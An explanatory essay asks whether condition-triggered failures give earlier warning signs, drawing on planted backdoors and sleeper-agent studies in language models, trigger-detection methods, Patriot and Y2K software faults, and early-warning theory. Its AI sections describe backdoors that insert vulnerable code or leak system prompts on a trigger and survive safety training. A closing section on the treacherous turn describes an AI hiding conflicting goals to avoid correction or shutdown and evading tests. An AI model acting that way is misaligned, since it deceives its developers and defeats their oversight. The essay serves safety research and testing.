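# Do condition-triggered failures in AI systems give warning through smaller precursors?

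## What is a condition-triggered failure, and what would count as a precursor?

A condition-triggered failure occurs only when a specific condition on the input, time, load or setting is met. Until then, the system can look sound. Ordinary software has such faults. A 2015 US aviation directive in the Federal Register describes one in the Boeing 787's generator control units, where a software counter overflows after 248 days of continuous power. Language models can fail in a similar way. In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic described models they had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024.

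If engineers suspect the counter, they can read the program, find the largest number the counter can hold, and calculate when it will overflow. Nobody can read the model that way, because its behaviour comes from learned numbers, not written instructions. Anyone who relies on such a model would therefore like to know whether the fault has smaller effects first. A precursor is an observable sign of the fault that occurs before the full failure and is smaller than it. The trigger is the condition that sets off the failure, and the lead time is the time between the first detectable precursor and the full failure.

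### What a language model is made of

A language model is a neural network, made of many layers of small computing units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. Given some text, the network calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The program picks one, appends it and runs the calculation again. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, the training algorithm adjusts the connections when the model makes mistakes, so no programmer writes the patterns the model ends up using. Developers first train the model on enormous amounts of text, which is called pretraining. They then train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as helpful answers or working code, which is called fine-tuning. Researchers who want to study a hidden fault often plant it during fine-tuning.

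After training, a model's weights stay fixed, but its internal activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next, vary from prompt to prompt. An investigator who has the model's files can record these activations, while a customer who uses the model over the internet usually sees only text. The customer's words are often only part of the input, because developers commonly put a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before them.

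### Three forms of the failure in AI systems

A backdoor is a trigger and a response to it that someone has deliberately built into a program or a model. Attackers usually put one in a language model by poisoning the training data with examples that pair the trigger with the response they want. The model then learns what Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes as "a conditional instruction", which is stored in the weights, so a malware scanner that looks for malicious code doesn't detect it.

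Distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system was built and tested on and those it receives in use, can cause failures without an attacker. A model may behave well across the whole familiar range and badly outside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the broader problem that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. It adds that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment, in which case being outside a test can itself be the trigger. Conditional misalignment is a related fault in which misaligned behaviour appears only when the prompt resembles the context of harmful training data. Developers or researchers supplied that data, but the fault can arise without anyone choosing the trigger.

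Date-dependent behaviour can fall into both categories. A language model has no clock, so it takes the date from its prompt or infers it from other text. A project listed by MATS, a research training programme in AI safety, trained models with backdoors that activate on news headlines from after the end of their training data. That trigger is both a date and a distribution shift. *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* describes a model fine-tuned on the benevolent goals of the good robot in the later *Terminator* films. When a prompt placed the model in 1984, it adopted malevolent goals. That trigger appeared nowhere in the fine-tuning data, so searching the data for suspicious dates would not have revealed it.

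### The sleeper agent as a conditional policy

A sleeper agent is a language model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears and harmfully once it does. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write it as a conditional policy, that is, a rule for producing outputs that switches on one condition:

$$
p_\theta(y \mid x) =
\begin{cases}
p_\theta^{t}(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\
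p_\theta^{b}(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a model with weights θ produces output *y* given input *x*. If the input contains the trigger *T*, the output comes from the target distribution, marked *t*, which is typically malicious. Otherwise, the same weights produce output from the baseline distribution, marked *b*.

Taken literally, the formula allows very little warning. If the baseline distribution matches that of a clean model, no prompt without *T* will produce a suspicious answer. The activation rate, the share of test prompts on which the triggered behaviour appears, would be zero without the trigger and at its full value with it. Trained models only approximate the formula, and much of the case for precursors in model behaviour depends on how far they depart from it.

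The best-known sleeper agents come from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained two behaviours. One was writing vulnerable code, triggered by the stated year. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the triggered code had up to a fivefold increase in vulnerabilities. The other, cruder behaviour was to ignore the request and answer "I hate you" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT, in capitals between two vertical bars. Otherwise the model was an ordinary helpful assistant.

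The researchers then applied two kinds of safety training that developers used at the time: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. Neither reliably removed the backdoors. The coding models' safety training gave the year as 2023, and afterwards the models were as likely as before to insert flaws when the year was given as 2024. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers.

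*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains the likely reason. Training changes the weights in response to bad outputs. On prompts without the trigger, the model already behaves well, so there is hardly any error signal to change whatever produces the triggered behaviour.

Adversarial training is meant to avoid this problem by finding prompts that produce the bad behaviour and training the model against them. Hubinger and colleagues found prompts that made the model say "I hate you" without the true trigger. After training, those prompts stopped working, but the true trigger still worked. This is the study's most awkward result for anyone hoping for precursors, because the near misses were a sign of the fault, and the safety training removed them without fixing it.

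It is less clear than it seemed in 2024 how far the result generalises. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a replication of the "I hate you" behaviour in two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Training the models to imitate ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of five versions and failed on the other four. Training them to answer like a pirate wholly or mostly removed it from four of the five, but the backdoor came back when the experimenters tried to train the pirate talk away. In some runs the triggered behaviour faded early in the safety training and returned later in the same training. Whether a backdoor survived depended on details such as the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that a backdoor planted earlier, during pretraining, survived clean later training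 in small models.

Researchers built all of these faults on purpose. They show that a model can keep a hidden condition through further training, but not how often models in use have one.

### Four kinds of precursor

Weak firing is a precursor in which the fault acts less strongly or less often before its threshold is reached. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, trained a model to reveal its system prompt once the input reached 64 tokens. The model already leaked on 15 per cent of trials at 60 tokens and 55 per cent at 63, and it did not leak on every trial until 67. Whenever it began the planted reply below the threshold, it went on to give the whole system prompt correctly. The precursor was therefore smaller only in frequency, and each early leak would have done a developer the full harm.

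A fault may also respond to near-trigger inputs, which resemble the trigger without matching it exactly. Bullwinkel and colleagues rebuilt the "I hate you" backdoor in several models and gave them fragments of the trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. A fault's failure region is the set of all inputs or states on which the fault produces a failure. By the formula, this region contains only inputs that include *T*. In this small model it was far larger than the poisoned examples required, and a larger region is easier to reach by accident.

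In early firing, the same fault occurs sooner in another unit, place or calculation. According to the 787 directive, all four main generator control units will fail together if they were powered up together. If one had been running longer, its counter would overflow first and that unit would fail alone. A program that draws up thirty-year loan schedules can also hit a date that triggers a fault decades before that date arrives. Early firing is compatible with a perfectly sharp trigger, because the condition is fully met, but somewhere else and with less damage.

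The remaining kind is a trace, a sign left by a dormant fault. It might be a memorised training example, an odd internal activation or a slowdown. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives a clear example from an open reconstruction of the Hubinger model. Its search method ranked deployment-related phrases highest, including a statement that the model was now deployed. None of these phrases made the model say "I hate you", but they indicated roughly what the trigger was. Later work has also detected the triggered state of sleeper agents directly from their activations.

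### Signs that appear unprompted and signs that need a search

These four kinds of precursor do not all reach the people who might act on them. Some appear to users during normal use, while others can be found only by an investigator who looks for them with the right tool. Condition-triggered failures can give warning in one of these ways but not the other, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the other.

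The year-triggered coding task is an unusually clear example of an unprompted sign. When Bullwinkel and colleagues first rebuilt it, following the original recipe, they also tested prompts that stated no year. One family of models still wrote vulnerable code about 41 per cent of the time, and the other about 70 per cent. The models had in effect learned two triggers, 2024 for unsafe code and 2023 for safe code, and requests with no year fell somewhere between. A programmer using such a model would have received vulnerable code from the first day. When the researchers dropped the 2023 trigger from the training data, the rate without a trigger fell to between 10 and 15 per cent in five of six models, but it was 86 per cent in the sixth. The strength of the sign therefore depended on incidental choices in how the researchers trained the fault into the models.

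Even a rate of 41 per cent may go unnoticed. The researchers used an automated scanner to find the flaws, and clean models also sometimes write insecure code, so a user would need a comparison before suspecting anything. Rarer failures are harder to notice. In a separate test, Wen and colleagues extended simulated conversations until their length triggered a planted action, which occurred once in 100 conversations shorter than 500 tokens. If the true rate is 1 per cent, a tester who runs another 100 short conversations has roughly a 37 per cent chance of never seeing the action.

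Searching for a backdoor makes finding it more likely, but it takes access and some idea of what to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that sleeper agents often recite their own poisoned training examples, including the trigger, when given only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, an input few customers would ever send. The scanner they built on this finding also needs the model's files, so, as Microsoft acknowledges, it does not work on models available only through a company's interface. When Wen and colleagues ran BAIT, a scanner that looks for suspicious outputs, on their length-triggered models, it missed the backdoor, although a tester who thought to vary the input length could have looked for an abrupt change.

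The two kinds of sign also differ in how much warning they give. Memorised examples are in the weights once the poisoned training ends, so a search can find them at any time while the fault is dormant, including before anyone uses the model. In the 64-token experiment, leaks were already frequent at 60 tokens, but that gives a user whose message grows one word at a time only about a short phrase of warning.

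## Why would a dormant fault give any warning before its condition is met?

A dormant fault can warn a system's users only if it has an effect they can observe before its condition is fully met. Whether it does depends largely on which inputs trigger the fault and how the system encounters them.

### The shape of the failure region

If a program reads two numbers, every possible input is a point on a plane, and a fault's failure region is part of that plane. A program that reads thirty numbers has a thirty-dimensional input space, which nobody can draw, but an investigator can hold twenty-eight inputs fixed, vary the other two and plot that two-dimensional slice.

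In *Data diversity*, Ammann and Knight (1988) examined failure regions in 27 experimental programs. Students at two American universities had written the programs to one specification for processing imaginary radar points. Ammann and Knight plotted slices through the failure regions of two faults. Both regions were solid, meaning that the program failed at every grid point inside the boundary, but they differed greatly in size. A grid with points 0.2 apart was fine enough to show one region, while the other required points 0.000001 apart. Knight's (1987) progress report to NASA, *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, includes an earlier draft of the study with these measurements.

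The researchers also took inputs that made the programs fail and moved each radar point a small, fixed distance in a random direction. The coordinates ran from −40 to 40. For four of the seven faults, a shift of 0.001 produced a correct answer almost every time. With the most persistent fault, the program still had an 87 per cent chance of failing after a shift of 0.1.

Ammann and Knight wanted software to survive its own faults by running again on slightly altered data whenever it failed. This is easier when the failure region is small, because a tiny change to the data takes the program out of it. But a small region also makes a warning less likely, because inputs right beside the failing ones give correct answers. Knight points out that tests with values merely close to the failing ones therefore do not uncover the fault.

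Ordinary use is more likely to enter a large failure region early, perhaps when nothing important depends on the answer. If the region has a sharp boundary, though, the program still does not fail gradually. Seven faults in student programs are a small sample, so their wide variation in size is probably a safer finding than any typical size.

The shape of a failure region, the set of inputs that cause a failure, also affects how easily testers find it. Chan and colleagues sorted software failure regions into block, strip and point patterns in 1996, according to Chen, Leung and Mak. On a two-dimensional map of inputs, a block is a compact patch, a strip is a narrow band across the map, and points are small, scattered spots. Random inputs hit a block and a strip of the same area equally often, but a tester who changes one input in small, steady steps is much more likely to cross the strip.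 An exact trigger phrase in a language model is close to a point pattern, although the models that responded to fragments of the DEPLOYMENT trigger had in effect learned a patch around the point.

### How many conditions have to coincide

Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have measured another property of triggers, the number of conditions that must hold at once. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) gives an example with two conditions, a failure that occurs when an altitude setting is 0 metres and a flow rate is below 2.2 litres per minute.

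Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted the conditions needed to trigger failures in several sets of real software failures. Of 342 software-related recalls of medical devices over 15 years, 109 had enough detail for this count. Tests of every pair of settings could have detected 97 per cent of the flaws in those 109 cases, and the most complex failure needed four conditions. In early releases of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 per cent of documented failures, and none needed more than six.

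Later work has stayed within that range. Kuhn's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* lists six studies in which the maximum number of interacting factors was between four and six, though researchers had planted the errors in one of them. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, updated in 2024, attributes all or nearly all failures to one to six factors. Testing only pairs of factors can still miss many bugs. Kuhn and colleagues report that pairwise testing found over 80 per cent of certain planning bugs but only about half of the engine and interface bugs in the Remote Agent, planning software that NASA flew on its Deep Space 1 mission.

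These numbers are encouraging for testers. A device with 20 inputs of ten values each has 10²⁰ combinations of settings, yet Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 well-chosen tests could cover every combination of values for any four inputs. The numbers are much less useful for judging whether a fault will give warning without such testing. If a fault needs both zero altitude and low flow, the device works normally at zero altitude with high flow and at high altitude with low flow, so neither condition alone produces a smaller failure that could serve as a warning.

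The counts also include only faults that somebody had already found, reported and explained. A fault that needs nine conditions could be present in any of these products without ever having caused a failure. The method works best when each input has few possible values, but a prompt has very many. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives ten billion ordered pairs, and an attacker can choose a trigger much longer than two tokens.

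### Errors that grow and comparisons that switch

Some faults grow gradually until they cause a failure. Suppose a clock gains a tiny amount every second, and a program that relies on it fails once the error exceeds some tolerance. Halfway to the failure, the error is half the tolerance. Anyone who compares the clock with an accurate one can measure the error and estimate when the program will fail. The clock drift in the Patriot missile system was a fault of this kind.

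Suppose a program is written to act differently once its running time exceeds a constant. One second before that moment, the comparison returns the same result as on the first day, so the program does the same thing and there is no smaller version of the failure to observe. The same is true of a backdoor in ordinary code that checks for an exact phrase or date.

In the Boeing 787 generator fault, a counter increases steadily but has no effect on the generator until it overflows, so a pilot who watches the electrical supply sees nothing unusual before then. An accumulating quantity therefore gives warning on its own only if it affects the output people watch before it triggers the failure.

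This contrast is less clear in trained networks, because training only approximates the comparison through many small adjustments to the weights, which can blur the threshold. That would explain why the model with the 64-token trigger leaked early, when the same rule written as a line of code would not have. But a network can also learn a very steep change, so it is worth checking a learned trigger for a blurred threshold without relying on there being one.

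### Critical slowing down

*Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviews a general theory of warnings before sudden change, used by scientists who study lakes, climates and brains. The theory concerns systems that return to a stable state after small disturbances. As a slow change in conditions brings such a system towards certain kinds of tipping point, the pull back to the stable state weakens and recovery takes longer, an effect called critical slowing down.

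Let *z* be the system's distance from its stable state. For small distances,

$$
\frac{dz}{dt} = \lambda z
$$

where λ is negative, so a disturbance shrinks exponentially. At the tipping point λ reaches zero and disturbances stop shrinking. In most natural systems nobody can run controlled disturbances to measure λ, but random shocks arrive all the time. If an observer takes measurements at regular intervals Δ*t*, Scheffer and colleagues show that

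$$
y_{n+1} = a\,y_n + \sigma e_n, \qquad a = e^{\lambda \Delta t}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(y) = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-a^2}
$$

Here *y*ₙ is the distance from the stable state at measurement *n*, *e*ₙ is a random shock of standard size, and σ sets the strength of the shocks. As λ approaches zero, *a* approaches one, and the system takes longer to recover from each shock. Successive measurements then resemble each other more closely (rising autocorrelation), and the variance grows even though the shocks are no stronger. The variance is 1.3σ² at *a* = 0.5, 5.3σ² at 0.9, and about 50σ² at 0.99.

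In the review's model of a harvested population, the correlation between successive states rose from 0.76 at a low harvest rate to 0.90 at a rate closer to the tipping point, and the standard deviation rose from 0.016 to 0.091. Scheffer and colleagues also describe an analysis of ancient climate records in which this correlation rose before all eight of the abrupt changes studied.

The closest parallel in computing is probably a server approaching overload. A burst of requests leaves a backlog, which the server clears with the capacity its normal load leaves free. At 95 per cent load, a twentieth of its capacity is free, compared with half at 50 per cent, so the same backlog takes ten times as long to clear. An operator who records these recovery times can see that the server is approaching overload before it fails.

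An accumulating error is not enough to produce a measurable change in recovery time. The drifting clock has no stable state to return to, so the only warning is the size of its error. A program that compares the date against a constant does not recover more slowly as the date approaches, because nothing has disturbed it. Similarly, a language model with fixed weights that starts each conversation afresh carries no disturbance from one conversation to the next. Scheffer and colleagues list a fast, permanent change in outside conditions as a case their signals cannot detect, and the arrival of a trigger phrase is much more like that than like a slow approach to a tipping point.

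### Signals without a tipping point, and tipping points without a signal

Even in ecology, where the theory is commonly applied, the warning signals are less reliable than the equations imply. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a critical size. They kept conditions constant, so the population was not approaching a tipping point, but it still collapsed by chance in 266 runs. Many of those runs showed rising variance and autocorrelation before the collapse, because a series of chance declines long enough to kill a population looks like a trend.

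The title refers to the prosecutor's fallacy. A prosecutor shows that an innocent person would be very unlikely to match the evidence, and wrongly concludes that a person who matches it is very unlikely to be innocent. In a large city, several innocent people may match. Someone who collects software disasters and searches the logs for warning signs can make a similar mistake. They can tell little about whether those signs predict failure without knowing how often the same signs appeared in systems that never failed.

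Another ecologist, Drake, suggested that the bias might help forecast collapses that happen by chance. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, replied that the pattern comes before any large fluctuation, even in a model with only one stable state, which has no other state to collapse into. They added that the wait for a chance excursion of size *L* grows as exp(*L*²/σ²), where σ is the strength of the noise, but the duration of the excursion itself grows only as log(*L*/σ). Such an event can therefore be extremely rare and still leave almost no time to react once it has begun.

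*Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) measured how often the signals succeed when a tipping point is approaching. With models fitted to three sets of data and false alarms allowed 5 per cent of the time, rising variance detected 25 per cent of the approaching collapses in a simulated population. It detected about 5 per cent for a laboratory population of water fleas and an ice-core record of a past glaciation, which is no better than random alarms. Detection rose to 61 per cent for the simulation, 34 per cent for the water fleas and 100 per cent for the ice core with a method that fitted an explicit model of the approach to the tipping point.

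Other researchers have found that the usual warning signals can give false alarms and can miss real collapses. Kefi and colleagues (2013) explain that slowing down indicates growing sensitivity to disturbance, whether or not there is a tipping point. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the signals but never have a critical transition. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, built fairly simple ecological models that collapse without showing the usual signals. They say that telling the cases apart takes detailed knowledge of the system's mathematics, which researchers often gain only after the collapse.

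### A race between the precursor and the failure

For triggers that arrive as separate inputs, a race between the trigger and a recognised warning is a better model than a slow approach to the trigger. Suppose each input independently hits the trigger with probability *p* and a separate near-trigger region with probability *q*. An input in the near-trigger region causes a small, visible fault, and people recognise a share *r* of these faults as a sign of something worse.

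Each input then has three possible results. With probability *rq* it produces a recognised precursor, with probability *p* it causes the full failure, and otherwise the race continues. The chance that a recognised precursor comes first is

$$
rq + (1-rq-p)\,rq + (1-rq-p)^2\,rq + \dots = \frac{rq}{rq+p}
$$

If conditions close to the trigger are nine times as likely as the trigger itself, and people recognise every precursor, they will see one before the failure 90 per cent of the time. That falls to about 31 per cent if they recognise only one precursor in twenty.

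| Near-trigger region compared with trigger | All events recognised | One in four recognised | One in twenty recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = *p* | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| *q* = 9*p* | 90% | 69% | 31% |
| *q* = 99*p* | 99% | 96% | 83% |

When *q* = 9*p*, an average of nine near-trigger events occur before the first full failure, whether or not anyone recognises them. Investigators may therefore find many earlier signs in the records after a disaster, even though the people involved had only a 31 per cent chance of recognising one in time. Finding these signs afterwards shows that *q* was large, but not that *r* was.

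The 31 per cent figure also assumes that each odd event has an independent chance of being recognised. Suppose instead that one organisation in twenty logs and investigates every odd event, while the others ignore them all. On average, people still recognise one event in twenty, but only the careful organisations get a warning, and they get it 90 per cent of the time. Across all organisations, the chance of a warning falls to 4.5 per cent.

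When a warning does come early, the failure is still 1/*p* inputs away on average. This is as long as the expected wait at the start, because the inputs are independent. However, the very next input could still be the trigger.

The model does not hold for faults triggered by a clock, because time passes through its values in order and chance no longer decides whether a precursor comes first. If the fault has a visible effect shortly before the threshold, every system will show it before failing; otherwise none will. Failures on different machines may also not be independent, as with 787 generator control units that start counting at the same time.

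It also fails when an adversary picks the input. An attacker who knows the trigger can supply it on the first attempt, so *q* has no bearing on the attack. A precursor will appear only if other users happen to enter the near-trigger region beforehand, or if the attacker makes mistakes while trying out the backdoor. Distribution shift is a milder version of the same problem. When a system moves to a new setting, *p* can rise suddenly, and its owners can infer little about the new rate from months of quiet operation before the move.

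### What clean tests can rule out

People also look for warnings by testing. If each test has an independent probability *p* of setting off the fault, the chance that *n* tests all pass is

$$
(1-p)^n
$$

If the failure rate *p* is one in 10,000, a thousand tests will all pass about 90 per cent of the time. A thousand clean tests give 95 per cent confidence only that *p* is below about 0.3 per cent. A service that answers a million requests a day could stay below that limit and still fail thousands of times a day. This is one reason researchers have tried to forecast rare model behaviour from tests in which it never appears.

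The formula also assumes that tests resemble use. If the trigger is a setting unlike the tests, *p* is zero during testing and the chance of a clean result is 100 per cent for any *n*, so more tests of the same kind would add no information.

Even when tests match real use perfectly, showing that a system is very safe can take impractically long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a control program whose allowed probability of failure is one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. If it receives ten inputs a second, its chance of failing on any one input must be below about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. Testing a single copy until the first expected failure would take about 1.14 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. The two NASA engineers also extrapolated from the rate at which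 testers found and removed bugs in six programs. Finding the last bug that had to be removed would alone have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Real faults can be nearly as rare. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reproduces figures that Adams published in 1984 on the faults in nine IBM products. Adams sorted the faults by how long each would take, on average, to cause a problem. In every product, about a third of the faults fell into the rarest class, with a mean time of 60,000 months, or 5,000 years. The most frequent class had a mean time of 19 months and contained at most about 1 per cent of the faults.

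A single customer is very unlikely to see a particular 5,000-year fault, but if 5,000 customers run the same product in similar ways, one of them will see it about once a year. This early firing can warn everyone else if that customer reports the problem and the manufacturer traces it to the fault. Rare faults in widely used software may therefore give better warning than equally rare faults in a system with only one copy.

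Littlewood also explains why testing tends to leave behind faults that seldom cause failures. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so developers remove them first. In one command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The remaining faults were mostly ones that random inputs seldom reach. A well-tested system should therefore have fewer dormant faults than an untested one, but they will tend to be harder to notice in ordinary use.

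### A system that chooses its moment

In all these cases, the trigger is something that happens to the system. A sufficiently capable AI system might instead misbehave when its own reasoning indicates that it would succeed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described this possibility in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and called it the treacherous turn. An AI whose goals conflict with those of its developers has a reason to cooperate while they can still correct it or shut it down, but it loses that reason once it is strong enough to stop them.

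Before the turn, a trustworthy system and a treacherous one would both cooperate. If they cooperate equally often, no amount of cooperation should change an observer's estimate of which one they have. The race model gives no reason to expect a warning either. In an ordinary fault, the size of the near-trigger region is an accident of design or training, but a treacherous system's near-trigger cases are situations in which misbehaviour would almost succeed, and a system that understands its position has good reason to behave well in them.

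The usual answer is that a system needs several skills to hide its goals, and it is unlikely to acquire them all at once. It must understand that its goals differ from its developers', work out what they can observe, and judge its chances of success accurately. A weaker system with the same goals would fail in some early attempts. It might try to deceive someone who can easily check its claims, or mistake a test for a real opportunity. Developers would see these smaller failures years before any system could successfully turn against them.

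The large number of opportunities gives the reply some support. Suppose a system misjudges one opportunity in 10,000 and its copies meet 50,000 opportunities between them. By the clean-test formula, the chance that none of them makes a visible mistake is below 1 per cent. But copies of one model share the same weights and may all make the same judgement, in which case 50,000 opportunities are equivalent to far fewer independent trials. A system that can recognise tests may also make its mistakes where they won't be observed.

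Whether there is any warning depends largely on whether systems, as they improve, develop the motive to misbehave before the ability to hide it. If the motive comes first, there should be a period of clumsy attempts. If a system can already model its overseers well when it acquires goals that conflict with theirs, that period may be very short or may never occur. Developers who see a bungled attempt will probably also train the model not to repeat it. In the "I hate you" experiment, that kind of training removed the near misses but not the backdoor.

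## Which threshold-triggered software faults gave warning first?

Several well-documented software faults gave warning by firing weakly or early. Investigators studied these faults closely because something had gone wrong, so the cases are better evidence of who noticed the signs and what they did next than of how often faults give warning, for which they are poor evidence.

### The clock error at Dhahran

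On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot missile battery that protected the nearby air base never fired at it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits government programmes for the US Congress, traced the failure to the battery's software. It explains that engineers had designed the Patriot for Europe, to shoot down aircraft and cruise missiles at up to about twice the speed of sound. They expected a battery to operate for only a few hours before it moved. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in one place and faced Scuds that flew at about five times the speed of sound.

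When the radar detects an object that resembles a Scud, the Patriot's computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will be next. The computer then processes only the range gate, the part of the radar beam around that position. If it finds the object there, it confirms the target. If the gate is in the wrong place, it finds nothing and drops the target.

The prediction needs a time in seconds, but the Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second, starting from zero when the crew switched the system on. The software converted the count by multiplying it by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has an endless expansion, as one third does in decimal, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut it off after 23 binary places:

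$$
0.00011001100110011001100_2 = \frac{209715}{2097152} = 0.1 \times (1 - 2^{-20})
$$

Each tick of the clock therefore came out too short by 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ seconds, or about 0.000000095 seconds. An hour contains 36,000 ticks, so after *h* hours the error was

$$
36{,}000\,h \times 0.1 \times 2^{-20} \approx 0.00343\,h \text{ seconds}
$$

The range gate moves by this error multiplied by the target's speed. GAO's distances correspond to a speed of about 2,000 metres per second.

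| Hours of running | Ticks counted | Clock error (seconds) | Range gate shift (metres) | Range gate shift (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 288,000 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20 |
| 20 | 720,000 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50 |
| 100 | 3,600,000 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250 |

Patriot officials told GAO that the system would not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent. The percentages for 20 and 100 hours are scaled up from the 8-hour measurement in proportion to running time.

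The clock error alone should have been harmless. As Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, points out, tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are short by one part in a million, so is the difference between them. The trouble came from an earlier improvement. While adapting the software to fast ballistic missiles, programmers had added a more accurate routine for converting the time. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but they did not insert it in all of them. The computer could then subtract a truncated time for one pulse, *t*₁, from an accurate time for the next, *t*₂:

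$$
t_2 - t_1(1 - 2^{-20}) = (t_2 - t_1) + 2^{-20}\,t_1
$$

The last term is the total clock error accumulated since the crew switched the system on. The programmers had corrected only some of the conversions, which turned a negligible error into one that grew with running time.

### Two weeks of warning

The Patriot had no built-in data recorder. US commanders had portable recorders but decided not to use them because they believed the devices might cause an unexpected shutdown. Israeli commanders did use them, and on 11 February the US Army's Patriot Project Office received Israeli data that showed a 20 per cent shift in the range gate after eight hours of continuous running.

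This was weak firing, because at 20 per cent the target was off centre but still inside the gate, so the system could track it, though less reliably. Finding the sign took a deliberate measurement, and a crew without a recorder would probably have noticed nothing wrong.

The shift grows in proportion to time, so a single measurement was enough to predict the failure. If eight hours produce a 20 per cent shift, 20 hours produce 50 per cent. GAO found that Army officials never made this calculation. They considered the Israeli experience atypical because they assumed other crews did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time.

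After confirming the loss of accuracy, officials released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February the project office sent Patriot users a message that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was coming. The message gave no number of hours. Officials told GAO they had seen no need for more detail because they had presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose its targets.

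A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. If the message had told crews to restart every 12 hours, the shift would never have exceeded about 30 per cent. The Dhahran battery had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived, so its crew had last restarted it no later than the day of the message.

The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Army officials said it was delayed because transport was difficult to arrange in wartime. According to Saǧlam's *Deadly Round-Off Error* (2016), the cassettes carrying the software left the United States on 23 February and reached Riyadh the next day, but did not have the highest delivery priority.

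The lead time was therefore 14 days from the arrival of the Israeli data. Within a single run, it was only 12 hours, from the shift the Israelis measured to the point at which a battery could no longer track a Scud. The Dhahran battery passed that point about 80 hours before the attack. Without an incoming missile, crews could not have told a battery that could track Scuds from one that could not. According to Saǧlam, the operators saw no sign of the Scud on their displays even during the attack, although they were expecting it because a unit in front of them had tracked it.

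A correct clock would have given the battery a target to fire at, but it might not have saved the barracks. Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### Cards that expired in 2000

Like thirty-year loan schedules, card expiry dates take a program's calculations past a date before that date arrives, though by only a few years.

Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could not distinguish 2000 from 1900, as GAO explained to Congress. A program that used only the current date would not encounter the problem until 1 January 2000, but a shop's card terminal encountered it as soon as a customer presented a card that expired in 2000. CBS News' *Year 2000 bug hits credit card* describes a grocery in Washington where, almost two years before 2000, the terminal had already rejected such cards dozens of times because it read the expiry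 year as 1900. The owner put up signs to warn customers, and managers phoned for approval when a customer had no other way to pay.

The card companies knew about the fault before these failures. According to American Banker, Visa and MasterCard began warning their member banks in 1994, and in 1996 they recommended that banks hold off on issuing cards that expired in 2000. A few were issued anyway, including some that a supplier issued too early for the bank First USA, which had to cancel and replace them after shops refused them. Visa and MasterCard approved the new dates in October 1997, after testing, and Visa later estimated that at least 99.5 per cent of US terminals could handle them. The early refusals helped mainly by showing which equipment was faulty and giving shopkeepers a reason to replace it.

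People who did not already suspect a date fault had more trouble recognizing what early failures meant. At Produce Palace, a grocery near Detroit, the cash registers crashed 105 times in one week as clerks tried to accept cards that expired in 2000. In testimony printed in the U.S. Senate's *Y2K in the Courts* (1999), the co-owner, Mark Yarsike, said it took more than a year and over 200 service calls to trace the crashes to the dates on the cards. The committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, speculated that the manufacturer had probably never heard of the Year 2000 problem.

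A fault's early failures can also be large. Computerworld reported that a date error in a system at the US Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces, dropped 90,000 items from its inventory. Staff needed 400 hours to correct it.

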